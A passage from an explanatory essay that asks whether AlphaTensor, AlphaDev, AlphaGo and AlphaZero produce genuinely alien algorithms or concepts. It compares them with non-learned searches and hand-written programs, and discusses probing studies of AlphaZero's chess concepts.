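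The method works because exchanging i and j reverses the sign of both factors in w. Their product stays the same, so the result of one multiplication can be used in two rows. Fawzi and colleagues proved that it works for every size and takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. For ten rows, that is 54 instead of 90. For large matrices, it takes about half as many as the best earlier method, and no method can do substantially better.

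People contributed some of the tidiness. AlphaTensor found many solutions of the same length, and the researchers noticed that in many of them one factor of each product was a single entry. They guessed that such solutions exist for every size, then proved it.

The other problem was cyclic convolution, which combines two lists of n numbers. It multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, then adds the products whose positions have the same sum, wrapping around after n. For (3, 1) and (2, 5), the results are 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11 and 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17. The Fourier transform, which breaks a list into regular waves, reduces the n² multiplications to n. In this example, the two products are (3 + 1)(2 + 5) = 28 and (3 − 1)(2 − 5) = −6. Half their sum and half their difference give the same results, 11 and 17.

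AlphaTensor rediscovered this method for lists of 2, 4 and 8 numbers in arithmetic modulo 17. Its raw output for four numbers was a table of 1s, 4s, 13s and 16s in no obvious order. The researchers rearranged the columns, rewrote the entries as powers of 4, and recognized the Fourier transform. They had adapted the system more heavily for this problem, splitting each move into three and penalizing non-standard ways of writing the same solution.

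Finding the Fourier transform among so many possibilities was an achievement, but it is weak evidence about style. Apart from reordering and rescaling, only one scheme uses n multiplications, so any method that reached that number had to find it. The skew-symmetric result is better evidence because many solutions were available to AlphaTensor, and it produced both tidy and untidy ones. That result and the differences between chips are evidence against a fixed alien style in the output. None of these experiments examined the networks' internal workings, so the networks may still have represented the problems in unfamiliar ways.

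### Automatic tuning without a learned model

Programs were tuning numerical code to particular machines long before AlphaTensor. FFTW, a widely used library for computing Fourier transforms, does this without a learned model. *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (Johnson and Frigo, 2008) explains that FFTW builds an algorithm from simple steps and selects the combination to suit the machine. The special-purpose compiler that writes the code for these steps unexpectedly produced some previously unknown algorithms, so novelty in this field doesn't require a trained network.

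FFTW also shows that operation counts predict speed poorly. For lists whose length is a power of two, the lowest known count is only about 25% below that of the standard 1965 algorithm, but Johnson and Frigo measured FFTW as 5 to 40 times faster than a typical textbook program. Shmuel Winograd's Fourier method minimizes multiplications but needs many additions, so it isn't worth using on processors that multiply quickly.

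Memory again explains much of the gap. A textbook program makes 20 passes over a list of about a million numbers (2²⁰), and if the processor's fast memory holds only 1,024 numbers, the program has to fetch the whole list again on each pass. Finishing one part of the problem before starting the next cuts this to roughly 11 fetches, and splitting the problem into pieces of 1,024 numbers cuts it to about two.

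FFTW's fast code looks very different from the textbook version. Johnson and Frigo write that many programmers find it hard to imagine a fast Fourier transform without a separate stage for reordering the data, yet FFTW can reorder the data as part of the calculation. People designed that feature, and in pursuing speed they too wrote programs that their colleagues found odd, as we would expect if unusual objectives make algorithms look strange.

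More recent tuners use language models to rewrite the code itself. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention, a routine used in many AI models, by up to 32.5%. AlphaEvolve changed low-level GPU instructions, which engineers usually leave alone because compilers have already optimized them heavily. Part of the gain may therefore come from improving code that engineers had neglected. We can't tell from this result whether a tuner without a language model could have found the same changes.

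## Sorting routines built one processor instruction at a time

AlphaDev applied AlphaTensor's approach to sorting a few numbers, with one reward for short programs and another for fast ones. Sorting three numbers is such a small problem that a search without a learned model has since found all the shortest programs of the kind AlphaDev sought. The learned model mattered more for routines whose length is a poor predictor of their speed.

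### Sorting without jumps

Programs that sort long lists usually split them into smaller and smaller pieces and sort the smallest pieces with a short special-purpose routine. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) reports that this routine is often insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and inserts it in the right place among those already sorted, as people do with playing cards.

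Insertion sort compares two items and jumps to different code depending on the result. Modern processors predict which way a jump will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often with shuffled items. A *sorting network* avoids this problem by using a fixed list of *comparators*, each of which compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. One network for three items compares the second and third positions, then the first and third, then the first and second. It turns 8, 5, 3 into 8, 3, 5, then 5, 3, 8, then 3, 5, 8.

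To carry out a comparator without a jump, programmers use *conditional moves*. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way, and otherwise does nothing. If registers x and y hold the two items, four instructions are enough:

1. Copy x into a spare register.
2. Compare y with x.
3. If y was smaller, copy y into x.
4. If y was smaller, copy the spare register into y.

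The first instruction is needed because the third may overwrite the old value of x. Each item also takes one instruction to load from memory and one to store, so a network with c comparators for n items takes 4c + 2n instructions. The best networks for three, four and five items have three, five and nine comparators, so they take 18, 28 and 46 instructions.

Programmers knew all this before AlphaDev. Codish and colleagues pointed out that insertion sort, written out in full without its checks for stopping early, is equivalent to a sorting network. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020) explains that some compilers turn comparators into conditional moves and others turn them into jumps. Its researchers therefore wrote the processor instructions themselves.

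### A game of appending instructions

AlphaDev plays a game that starts with an empty program. Each move appends one instruction, and a single wrong instruction can ruin the program. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs. The network takes as input the program so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory. The reward depends on how correct the output is, with a penalty for either the program's length or its running time.

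These programs contain no specific numbers, so only the relative order of the inputs matters, and a complete test can try every possible order. Counting ties, three numbers can be arranged in 13 ways, four in 75 and five in 541. A sorting network needs even less testing, because a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list of the same length. That shortcut fails for programs built from separate instructions. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues print a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-item list of 0s and 1s but gets 4, 3, 2, 1 wrong.

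People also limited the moves AlphaDev could make in the game. For example, it had to use registers and read memory locations in a fixed order, and it couldn't make two comparisons in a row. Training took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's AI chips, with up to 512 processes playing the games. When the reward depended on the number of instructions, Mankowitz and colleagues got these results.

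| Items | Sorting network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

A modified version saved three instructions in the routine for sorting six items, two for seven and one for eight. It also learned from correct programs that weren't the shortest, which gave it some help.

### The missing copy

AlphaDev removed one instruction from the routine for sorting three items, a copy into a spare register. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, rewrote the routine in a more readable form and marked the unnecessary copy, which is at the start of the last comparator.

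The three items are A, B and C. The first comparator puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The second compares A with C. The larger is the largest of all three and goes last, and the smaller, m, goes into a new register. The register that held A still holds it. The last comparator has to put the smaller of B and m first. The standard program begins this step by copying m over the old A, but the shorter program doesn't. Here is what happens when A is the smallest, the middle or the largest item.

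| Items | B and C after first comparator | m | A's register holds | Skipped copy would write | First item at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 5, 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, already there |
| 5, 8, 3 | 3, 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3, copied from B |
| 8, 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3, copied from B |

In the first two rows, the copy would replace a number with itself. In the third, it would change the register, but the next conditional move overwrites it. The copy could matter only if m were smaller than B and different from A, which is impossible because m is either A or C, and C is never smaller than B. The program can therefore compute min(A, B) where the standard one computes min(A, B, C). This shortcut depends on the first comparator. Without that comparator, the shortened steps would lose the 3 when starting from 8, 5, 3.

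AlphaDev found a similar saving inside a routine that sorts eight items. At one point in the routine, earlier comparators guarantee that D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C, so the program can compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead of max(B, min(A, C, D)).

Mankowitz and Michi likened these two shortcuts to AlphaGo's move 37, which startled spectators of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The comparison describes how the shortcuts look to people and isn't evidence of how AlphaDev found them. AlphaDev builds each program from nothing. Justine wrongly described it as deleting instructions at random to see what breaks, but deletion would have worked. If we delete each instruction in turn from Justine's 18-instruction version and test what is left on all 13 arrangements, we find the shorter program within 18 attempts.

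The saving also depends on the processor. On x86 processors, which AlphaDev wrote code for, a conditional move overwrites one of its inputs, so programs need spare copies of some values. Arm processors have an instruction that chooses between two registers and writes the result to a third. Justine's Arm routine for three items has 13 instructions and no copies to remove.

Removing the copy may not make the program any faster. Many processors copy between registers just by relabelling them, though Ullrich and Hack note that the instruction still takes up space and has to be decoded. The programmer zeux (2023) published test code to show that the change makes no difference to speed.

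DeepMind nevertheless reported large gains after translating AlphaDev's routines into C++ and adding them to LLVM's libc++, a widely used library. In the supplement's tests on an Intel processor, the time to sort five whole numbers fell 71%, from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds. It fell 64% for four numbers, even though AlphaDev had found nothing shorter than the standard network for that size. In Justine's translation, the new library routine for four items is an ordinary network of five comparators. The 64% must therefore come mainly from replacing the library's old code with conditional moves, a technique people already knew. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the conditional moves and the shortcut.

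For long lists the differences were small. With 262,144 items, results ranged from a 2.8% gain to a 1.2% loss, depending on the processor and the type of number. Justine found that a sorting program ran about 7% faster when plain insertion sort replaced all the small routines.

### When shorter isn't faster

Program length was a reasonable objective for the fixed-size routines. Mankowitz and colleagues generated correct programs of various lengths, timed them, and found correlations of 0.98 or higher between length and running time for routines that sort three to seven items.

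They also wanted routines that sort lists of *up to* three, four or five items. Such a program has to check the list's length and jump to the right instructions, and then a shorter program is no longer reliably faster. The correlation between program length and running time was 0.65 for lists of up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. They therefore used both rewards for these routines, in separate runs.

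| List | Standard length | AlphaDev's length when rewarded for length | Time saved when rewarded for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

Programs this short are hard to time because other work on the machine interferes. Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind ran each program they timed on 10,000 random inputs on many machines, and used a figure near the fast end of the measurements because interference nearly always slows a program down. This was too slow to do for every candidate, so part of AlphaDev's network learned to predict running time, and the researchers had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

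The two rewards can favour very different programs. In one experiment, AlphaDev worked on a programming competition problem that a person had solved in 13 instructions. Its solution used 29 instructions but ran in 12% less time, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. A reward for short programs would have heavily penalised it.

AlphaDev's program for lists of up to four looks unlike the standard one, and Mankowitz and colleagues call its approach "completely different". The standard program checks the length and then runs a separate network for two, three or four items. AlphaDev's works like this:

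1. If there are two items, sort them and stop.
2. Otherwise, sort the first three.
3. If there is a fourth, put it in its place among the other three.

Given 6, 2, 9, 4, the routine first produces 2, 6, 9, 4 and then moves the 4 to give 2, 4, 6, 9. Moving the last item into place is the final step of insertion sort, which programmers learn early and libraries already used for short lists. Plain insertion needs six comparators to sort four items, one more than the best network, but it lets the same three-item code serve lists of three and four items. The idea is not alien, although AlphaDev may have been the first to arrange the routine this way.

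A routine for reading numbers in Google's VarInt format contains a stranger trick. To save space, VarInt splits a number into groups of seven bits and stores each group in a byte, with the low-order group first. The first bit of each byte is 1 if another byte follows and 0 if not. The number 300 is stored as 10101100 00000010. To read it, a program drops the first bit of each byte and reverses the order of the groups, which gives 0000010 0101100, or 300 in binary.

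AlphaDev tests and clears the first bit with a single addition, where a program would normally use a separate instruction for each step. The first byte above is 172, and adding −128 leaves 44, which is the same byte with its first bit cleared. The addition also records in a processor flag whether the bit was 1. AlphaDev's routine has 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the human-written version. It contains no jumps and runs about three times as fast on single values. Massalin's superoptimizer, which used no machine learning, found similar tricks with the carry bit, so this one isn't strong evidence of alien cognition either.

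Researchers have since used measured speed to train language models that write processor instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes SuperCoder, a 2025 system whose programs became faster and more often correct after this training.

### Random changes to a working program

DeepMind ran its own version of the replication test with AlphaDev-S, which uses the same instructions and correctness test as AlphaDev but has no trained network. It makes a random change to a program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing a register, and usually keeps the change if it improves a score that combines correctness and length. Mankowitz and colleagues gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

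AlphaDev-S never found the shortest routine for three, four or five items when it started from an empty program. When it started from a working program close to the best, such as a standard sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's length for all three sizes and needed less computing. This isn't surprising for three items, since deleting one instruction from the starting program can be enough. AlphaDev reached those lengths without a working program to start from, which random changes alone didn't manage.

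For lists of varying length, AlphaDev-S found no solution when it started from an empty program, and when it started from a working one, it produced slower routines than AlphaDev did. It searched as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev searched at most 12 million. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev-S stays close to its starting point, while AlphaDev's predictions of future reward lead it to programs farther away.

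But the two systems had different objectives. Timing every program AlphaDev-S tried would have been too slow, so it searched for short programs, and the researchers picked out the fastest afterwards. For lists of up to five items, longer programs tended to be faster, so this objective steered the search away from them. We therefore can't tell how much of AlphaDev's advantage came from better search and how much from a better objective. Either way, AlphaDev's network contributed to the advantage, because its predictions of running time made speed a practical objective.

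### Finding every shortest program for three items

Ullrich and Hack's search uses no trained network and starts from an empty program. It leaves out the instructions for loading and storing, so its count for sorting three items is 11 instructions, compared with AlphaDev's 17.

For each unfinished program, the search records what the program does to every possible ordering of the inputs. Three items have six orderings. A comparator on the last two leaves only three, because B and C are now always in order. A comparator on the first and third leaves two, and the last comparator leaves one, the sorted list. The number of orderings that remain is therefore a good measure of progress, and the search extends the programs with the fewest first. It also applies rules that Ullrich and Hack worked out by thinking about sorting:

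- Reject a program that has overwritten the last copy of one of the numbers.
- Reject a program if any single ordering would take more instructions to sort than remain.
- If two programs leave the same contents in every register for every ordering, keep one.
- Reject a program that has more orderings left than the best program one instruction shorter, multiplied by a chosen factor.

Only the last of these rules can discard a shortest program. With a factor of 1, it keeps 222 of the 5,602 shortest programs for three items, while a factor of 2 keeps all of them. The enumeration times below use a factor of 1.

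| Items | Enumeration | AlphaDev | AlphaDev-S, from a working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours | about 5.75 hours |

Ullrich and Hack ran their search on a notebook computer and took the times for comparison from DeepMind's paper. With a factor of 2, their search took 0.63 seconds for three items and just under 13 minutes for four. Even a simple version, which tried programs in order of length on one processor core, took only 56 seconds for three items.

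For three and four items, a search without a learned model finds programs as short as AlphaDev's. The result for five items is less clear. Ullrich and Hack give the shortest length as about 33 instructions, which makes 43 with loading and storing, one more than AlphaDev's best. Their search may have missed a shorter program, or the two counts may not be quite comparable.

They also ran the search for four items without the risky rule, and in two weeks it ruled out every possible program of 19 instructions. This proves that the standard network's 20 is the minimum with these instructions, so AlphaDev's tie at 28 was the best possible result.

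The 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three items each use 11 instructions, one fewer than the standard network, so a person who insisted on 11 would also have had to write something odd. Ullrich and Hack counted only 23 different mixes of instructions among these programs, many of which differ only in the order of instructions or the choice of registers. For four items, they found more than 2.2 million shortest programs, with 63 mixes.

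Ullrich and Hack timed every program on the full list. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test and the slowest 10.9, although all have the same number of instructions. DeepMind's near-perfect correlation between length and speed therefore doesn't capture the large variation among programs of the same length. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th of roughly 5,600, slightly behind an ordinary C++ routine that Ullrich and Hack wrote by hand. Inside two complete sorting programs, AlphaDev's program ranked 1,129th and 2,113th.

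The ranking is a slightly unfair test of AlphaDev, because its reward for sorting three items was based on instruction count and didn't distinguish between 17-instruction programs. But the ranking does show that AlphaDev's program wasn't exceptional even among programs of its own length.

### How much of this was brute force?

Ullrich and Hack's search reproduced AlphaDev's results, but for five items both methods tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Ullrich and Hack allowed four kinds of instruction, each acting on two registers. With five items and one spare register, there are 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 possible instructions, and so 144³³, or about 10⁷¹, possible programs of 33 instructions. Their search visited about 6 million states, roughly the number of programs that AlphaDev explored. It was more selective than AlphaDev on smaller problems, visiting 7,000 states against AlphaDev's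 400,000 programs for three items, and 70,000 against a million for four.

Both methods therefore relied heavily on guidance. Ullrich and Hack wrote rules for their search. DeepMind's researchers also wrote some rules by hand, but AlphaDev's network had to learn most of its guidance. The rules that worked for Ullrich and Hack are easy to state, such as not losing any of the numbers and leaving as few orderings as possible. AlphaDev's network may have learned something equivalent but, as with AlphaTensor, we can't tell from its output.

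General-purpose methods that weren't designed for sorting did badly. Ullrich and Hack tried several kinds:

- Solvers that check logical formulas found a program for three items in 25 to 97 minutes, or not at all.
- Of the constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of conditions, only one succeeded. It took about four minutes, or under a second with two extra rules about comparisons.
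- The best planning program, designed to find sequences of actions, took about 3.5 seconds.
- Stoke, an established program that makes random changes much as AlphaDev-S does, failed for three items even when it started from a working program.

None of them found a correct program for sorting four items, even with a week on a machine with a terabyte of memory. In one attempt, Ullrich and Hack checked four-item programs on only some of the orderings. The solver produced a program after 23 minutes, but that program and all the later ones were wrong.

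These failures help explain why AlphaDev was impressive in 2023. DeepMind's exhaustive search for a routine to sort three items had taken more than three days. Ullrich and Hack's much faster search came later, when they already knew AlphaDev's results. They also considered only programs without jumps, so nobody has yet shown that enumeration can produce the routines for lists of varying length.

### Shorter programs written by a person

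The shortest program depends on which instructions are allowed. Some x86 instructions directly find the smaller or larger of two numbers. When Ullrich and Hack switched to these, their search took four milliseconds to find an eight-instruction program that sorts three items. This program ran faster than any of the 5,602 programs.

Cassio Neri wrote an even shorter program by hand. It has 14 instructions, including loading and storing, which is three fewer than AlphaDev's by the same count. The program uses a loop. It puts the first two items in order and compares the second with the third. If those are in order it stops, and otherwise it swaps them and goes back to the beginning. Given 3, 2, 1, it produces 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. This is a form of bubble sort, one of the first sorting methods that students learn. Because the loop repeats instructions, the program carries out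 20 of them to sort 3, 2, 1. It carries out 10 on a list already in order.

Neri's 15-instruction program has no jumps and nothing like a comparator. It compares all three pairs of items, combines the results into a single number, i, and uses i to look up in a table where each item should go. The program sets i to −1 if the second item is smaller than the first, and to 0 otherwise. It then doubles i, adding 1 if the third item is smaller than the second, and doubles it again, adding 1 if the third is smaller than the first.

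For 3, 1, 2, the second item is smaller than the first, so i starts at −1. The third item is not smaller than the second, so i becomes −2. The third item is smaller than the first, so i becomes −4 + 1 = −3. The table entries for −3 move the first item to the last place, the second to the first place and the third to the middle, which gives 1, 2, 3.

The table has 24 entries, three for each of eight values of i. Two values can never occur, because the answers would contradict each other, and Neri filled their entries with 9s. The table doesn't count towards the program's length because it is data, not instructions. Neri sets i to −1 or 0 with the same carry-bit trick that Massalin's sign program uses.

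The loop is a clear counterexample to DeepMind's claim that 17 instructions is the minimum. The second program is a weaker counterexample because, as Neri noted in a later correction, it works only if none of the numbers is negative. The carry bit ignores signs, so −1 counts as larger than 1. Ullrich and Hack's search confirms DeepMind's figure for programs without jumps that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves.

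Neri also wrote a plain C version of the standard network, and said that others had very probably written it before. Compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program has, but in his tests AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer.

Programmers who didn't know where these routines came from would probably find Neri's 15-instruction program the strangest. AlphaDev's routine is a standard sorting network with one copy instruction missing, and Neri's loop is bubble sort. The 15-instruction program was written by a person who wanted to use as few instructions as possible and allowed himself some that AlphaDev didn't have.

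## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: unusual moves and what the networks represent

Nobody knows what the networks behind the sorting routines and multiplication schemes learned, but game-playing networks are better understood. Researchers have compared what they found inside several of them with human chess ideas, and in some cases altered the networks' internal workings to see whether their moves changed. Most of what they found is familiar, but some of it may not be, and that part is the best evidence so far for alien cognition.

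### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that Lee was famous for unconventional play and had predicted that he would win in a landslide.

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Professionals concentrate on the third and fourth lines early in the game, and pressing from the fifth seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that AlphaGo's creative moves surprised the expert commentators in this game, which AlphaGo won. In a comment quoted by Google DeepMind, Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine"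 that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind.

AlphaGo contained two networks. The policy network had learned to suggest moves from thousands of expert games, and the value network predicted the winner from a position. After the game, David Silver, who led the project, found that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand probability that a person would play move 37.

That figure estimates how likely a human player was to choose the move, not how good the move was. It is also less remarkable than it sounds, because an early Go position has more than 300 legal moves, most of them so bad that a professional would almost never play them. Move 37 was unusual because it was both unlikely and good.

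The tree search decided to play it. A simplified version of the rule that such a search uses to choose which move to examine next is:

score = estimated chance of winning + prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The *prior* is the policy network's probability for the move. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.5 and an estimated 55% chance of winning, while an unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting guess of 50%. After 1,000 visits to the favourite, the scores are 0.566 and 0.503, so the search stays with the favourite. As visits to the favourite accumulate, its bonus shrinks and the unlikely move's bonus grows. After about 260,000 visits, the unlikely move has the higher score and the search tries it. If the value network rates the resulting positions highly, the move's estimated chance of winning rises and the search visits it much more often.

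AlphaGo's search had to be broad enough to reach move 37, but it also needed a way to evaluate the move as good. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing against itself, because it couldn't have learned it from human games. Another copy trained on the same human games might never have explored such moves in self-play, and so never learned their value.

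For Go as a whole, the replication test favours the learned model. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on a computer science blog, points out that programs that relied mainly on exact calculation had stayed far below professional players. This was still true ten years after programs began evaluating positions by playing out random games. We can't tell from this whether a plain search would have found move 37, since a weak program can find a good move for bad reasons.

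### AlphaZero's "almost alien" chess

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo's combination of network and tree search but learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

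MIT Technology Review reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder and a strong chess player, told a conference that AlphaZero plays "in a third, almost alien, way", unlike either a human or a program. The Kurzweil Library's *AlphaZero’s ‘alien’ superhuman-level program masters chess in 24 hours* (2017) adds that he compared it to "chess from another dimension".

Breadth of search alone doesn't explain this style. AlphaZero's play was stranger than Stockfish's, but it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero still examined far more positions than a person can, and its play might have been less surprising if it had searched at human speed.

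The objective is a more promising explanation. AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result of the game, with no credit for material (the pieces a player has left) or for winning quickly or in good style. Chess players learn early that a queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook about five, and the programmers of older engines wrote in similar values. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than human players do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They suggest that objectives account for part of the difference, because AlphaZero learns to play the best move, while people also try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

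But grandmasters want to win too, and they care about material mainly because it usually helps them win. They and AlphaZero share a final goal and differ more in their rules of thumb for reaching it. Training the same system with an extra reward for keeping material would be a better test of the objective's influence. If its style became ordinary, the original objective would explain much of the strangeness.

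Some of AlphaZero's chess was familiar. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* reports that the program rediscovered common human openings and ideas about king safety and pawn structure. The chess master Matthew Sadler was struck by how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king", a plan any club player would recognise.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human ideas inside the network.

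The network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. To look for a concept in a layer, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For example, they chose weights so that the total indicated whether the player to move could capture the enemy queen. If a probe works on positions that were not used to set its weights, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

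"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games to test probes for more than a hundred concepts, including the parts of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. The probes could recover many of these concepts from the network's activations, at least approximately. Most were hard to read until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then became much clearer. In the trained network, they typically emerged over the first ten of its 20 main layers.

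McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. The weights that worked best settled close to the piece values in chess manuals, although nobody had given AlphaZero those values. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important later. Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions from different stages of training and saw a similar order. The earliest version misjudged material, and later ones improved mostly in judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

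However, AlphaZero didn't retrace the history of human chess. At the start of training it gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, and by the end its preferences were about as varied as an even choice among seven. Recorded human play became more varied over time, from the equivalent of an even choice among 1.3 first moves before 1800 to 3.7 in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century.

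The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared which moves each version preferred in the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening. Black's two main replies are a knight move to f6 and a pawn move to a6, and many experts today consider them equally good.

| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
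| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly preferred one reply, but the networks were evenly split on which one. This preference, at least, arose by chance in training and is not evidence of a single machine approach to chess.

The probes could only detect concepts that the researchers thought to look for, and a successful probe doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the information it finds. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network at first, then harder. The researchers also looked for recurring patterns without specifying a concept, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Those layers may contain concepts unfamiliar to humans, or they may just be turning an ordinary assessment of the position into a choice of move.

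### Concepts absent from human games

Schut and colleagues went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge, and assume that it corresponds to a list of weights that one can apply to a layer's numbers, as a probe does. Since they had no human labels to guide them, they used AlphaZero's own search:

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
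2. Run the tree search from each position. Record the line of play it prefers and some that it rejects.
3. Find weights that give a higher total at every step of the preferred line than at the matching step of the rejected lines.
4. Among all the weights that satisfy this condition, choose those with the smallest total size. This makes most of them zero, so the concept involves as few of the layer's numbers as possible.

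Suppose a layer has only three numbers. The preferred line produces (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 0), while a rejected line produces (4, 1, 1) and then (2, 2, 0). Putting all the weight on the second number satisfies the condition, since 5 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 2. The first number alone would fail at the first step, where 2 is less than 4. Reversing the condition finds concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

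A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, so it is easy to find weights that satisfy a few conditions by chance. The researchers therefore had to filter the results heavily.

Their first filter checked whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. Some students learned in 50 passes through a small set of examples what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

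The second filter checked for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games into the network and counted how many independent directions the network's lists of numbers covered. In layer 19, the count was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The same count for the raw input was slightly higher for the human games, so the difference didn't come from AlphaZero's positions being more varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than one candidate in 50 passed both filters.

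The second filter measures novelty only indirectly. Both sets of positions passed through AlphaZero's network, so comparing them shows which patterns, as the network encodes them, are rare in human games. A grandmaster may have considered a rare plan and rejected it, or may avoid the openings in which it arises.

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. The grandmasters first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no name or explanation for the idea behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

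| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by the usual piece values. White is better after the trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

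A second puzzle for the same concept involved a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's first move useful but said that the pawn advance was "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, and admitted that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Chess players know every element of the concept but were surprised by the combination.

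The study is too small to prove much. The researchers call it a proof of concept, and say that seeing AlphaZero's answers may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for odd moves. They had a control for this when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have served as that control. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random.

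The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error, or margin of uncertainty, of 0.12. But if we treat each concept as one observation, eight gains and two losses that add up to a net 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If each of the ten changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

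The evidence is mixed on the three requirements that Pierucci and colleagues set for a foreign concept. The same weights pick out related plans in different positions, and the researchers had trouble putting the idea into words. But they tested the concepts by teaching them, and didn't show that changing the pattern inside AlphaZero would change its moves. If world champions can learn a concept from four examples, it isn't beyond human understanding, though AlphaZero may still represent the game in a way that people ordinarily don't.

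### What remains without search

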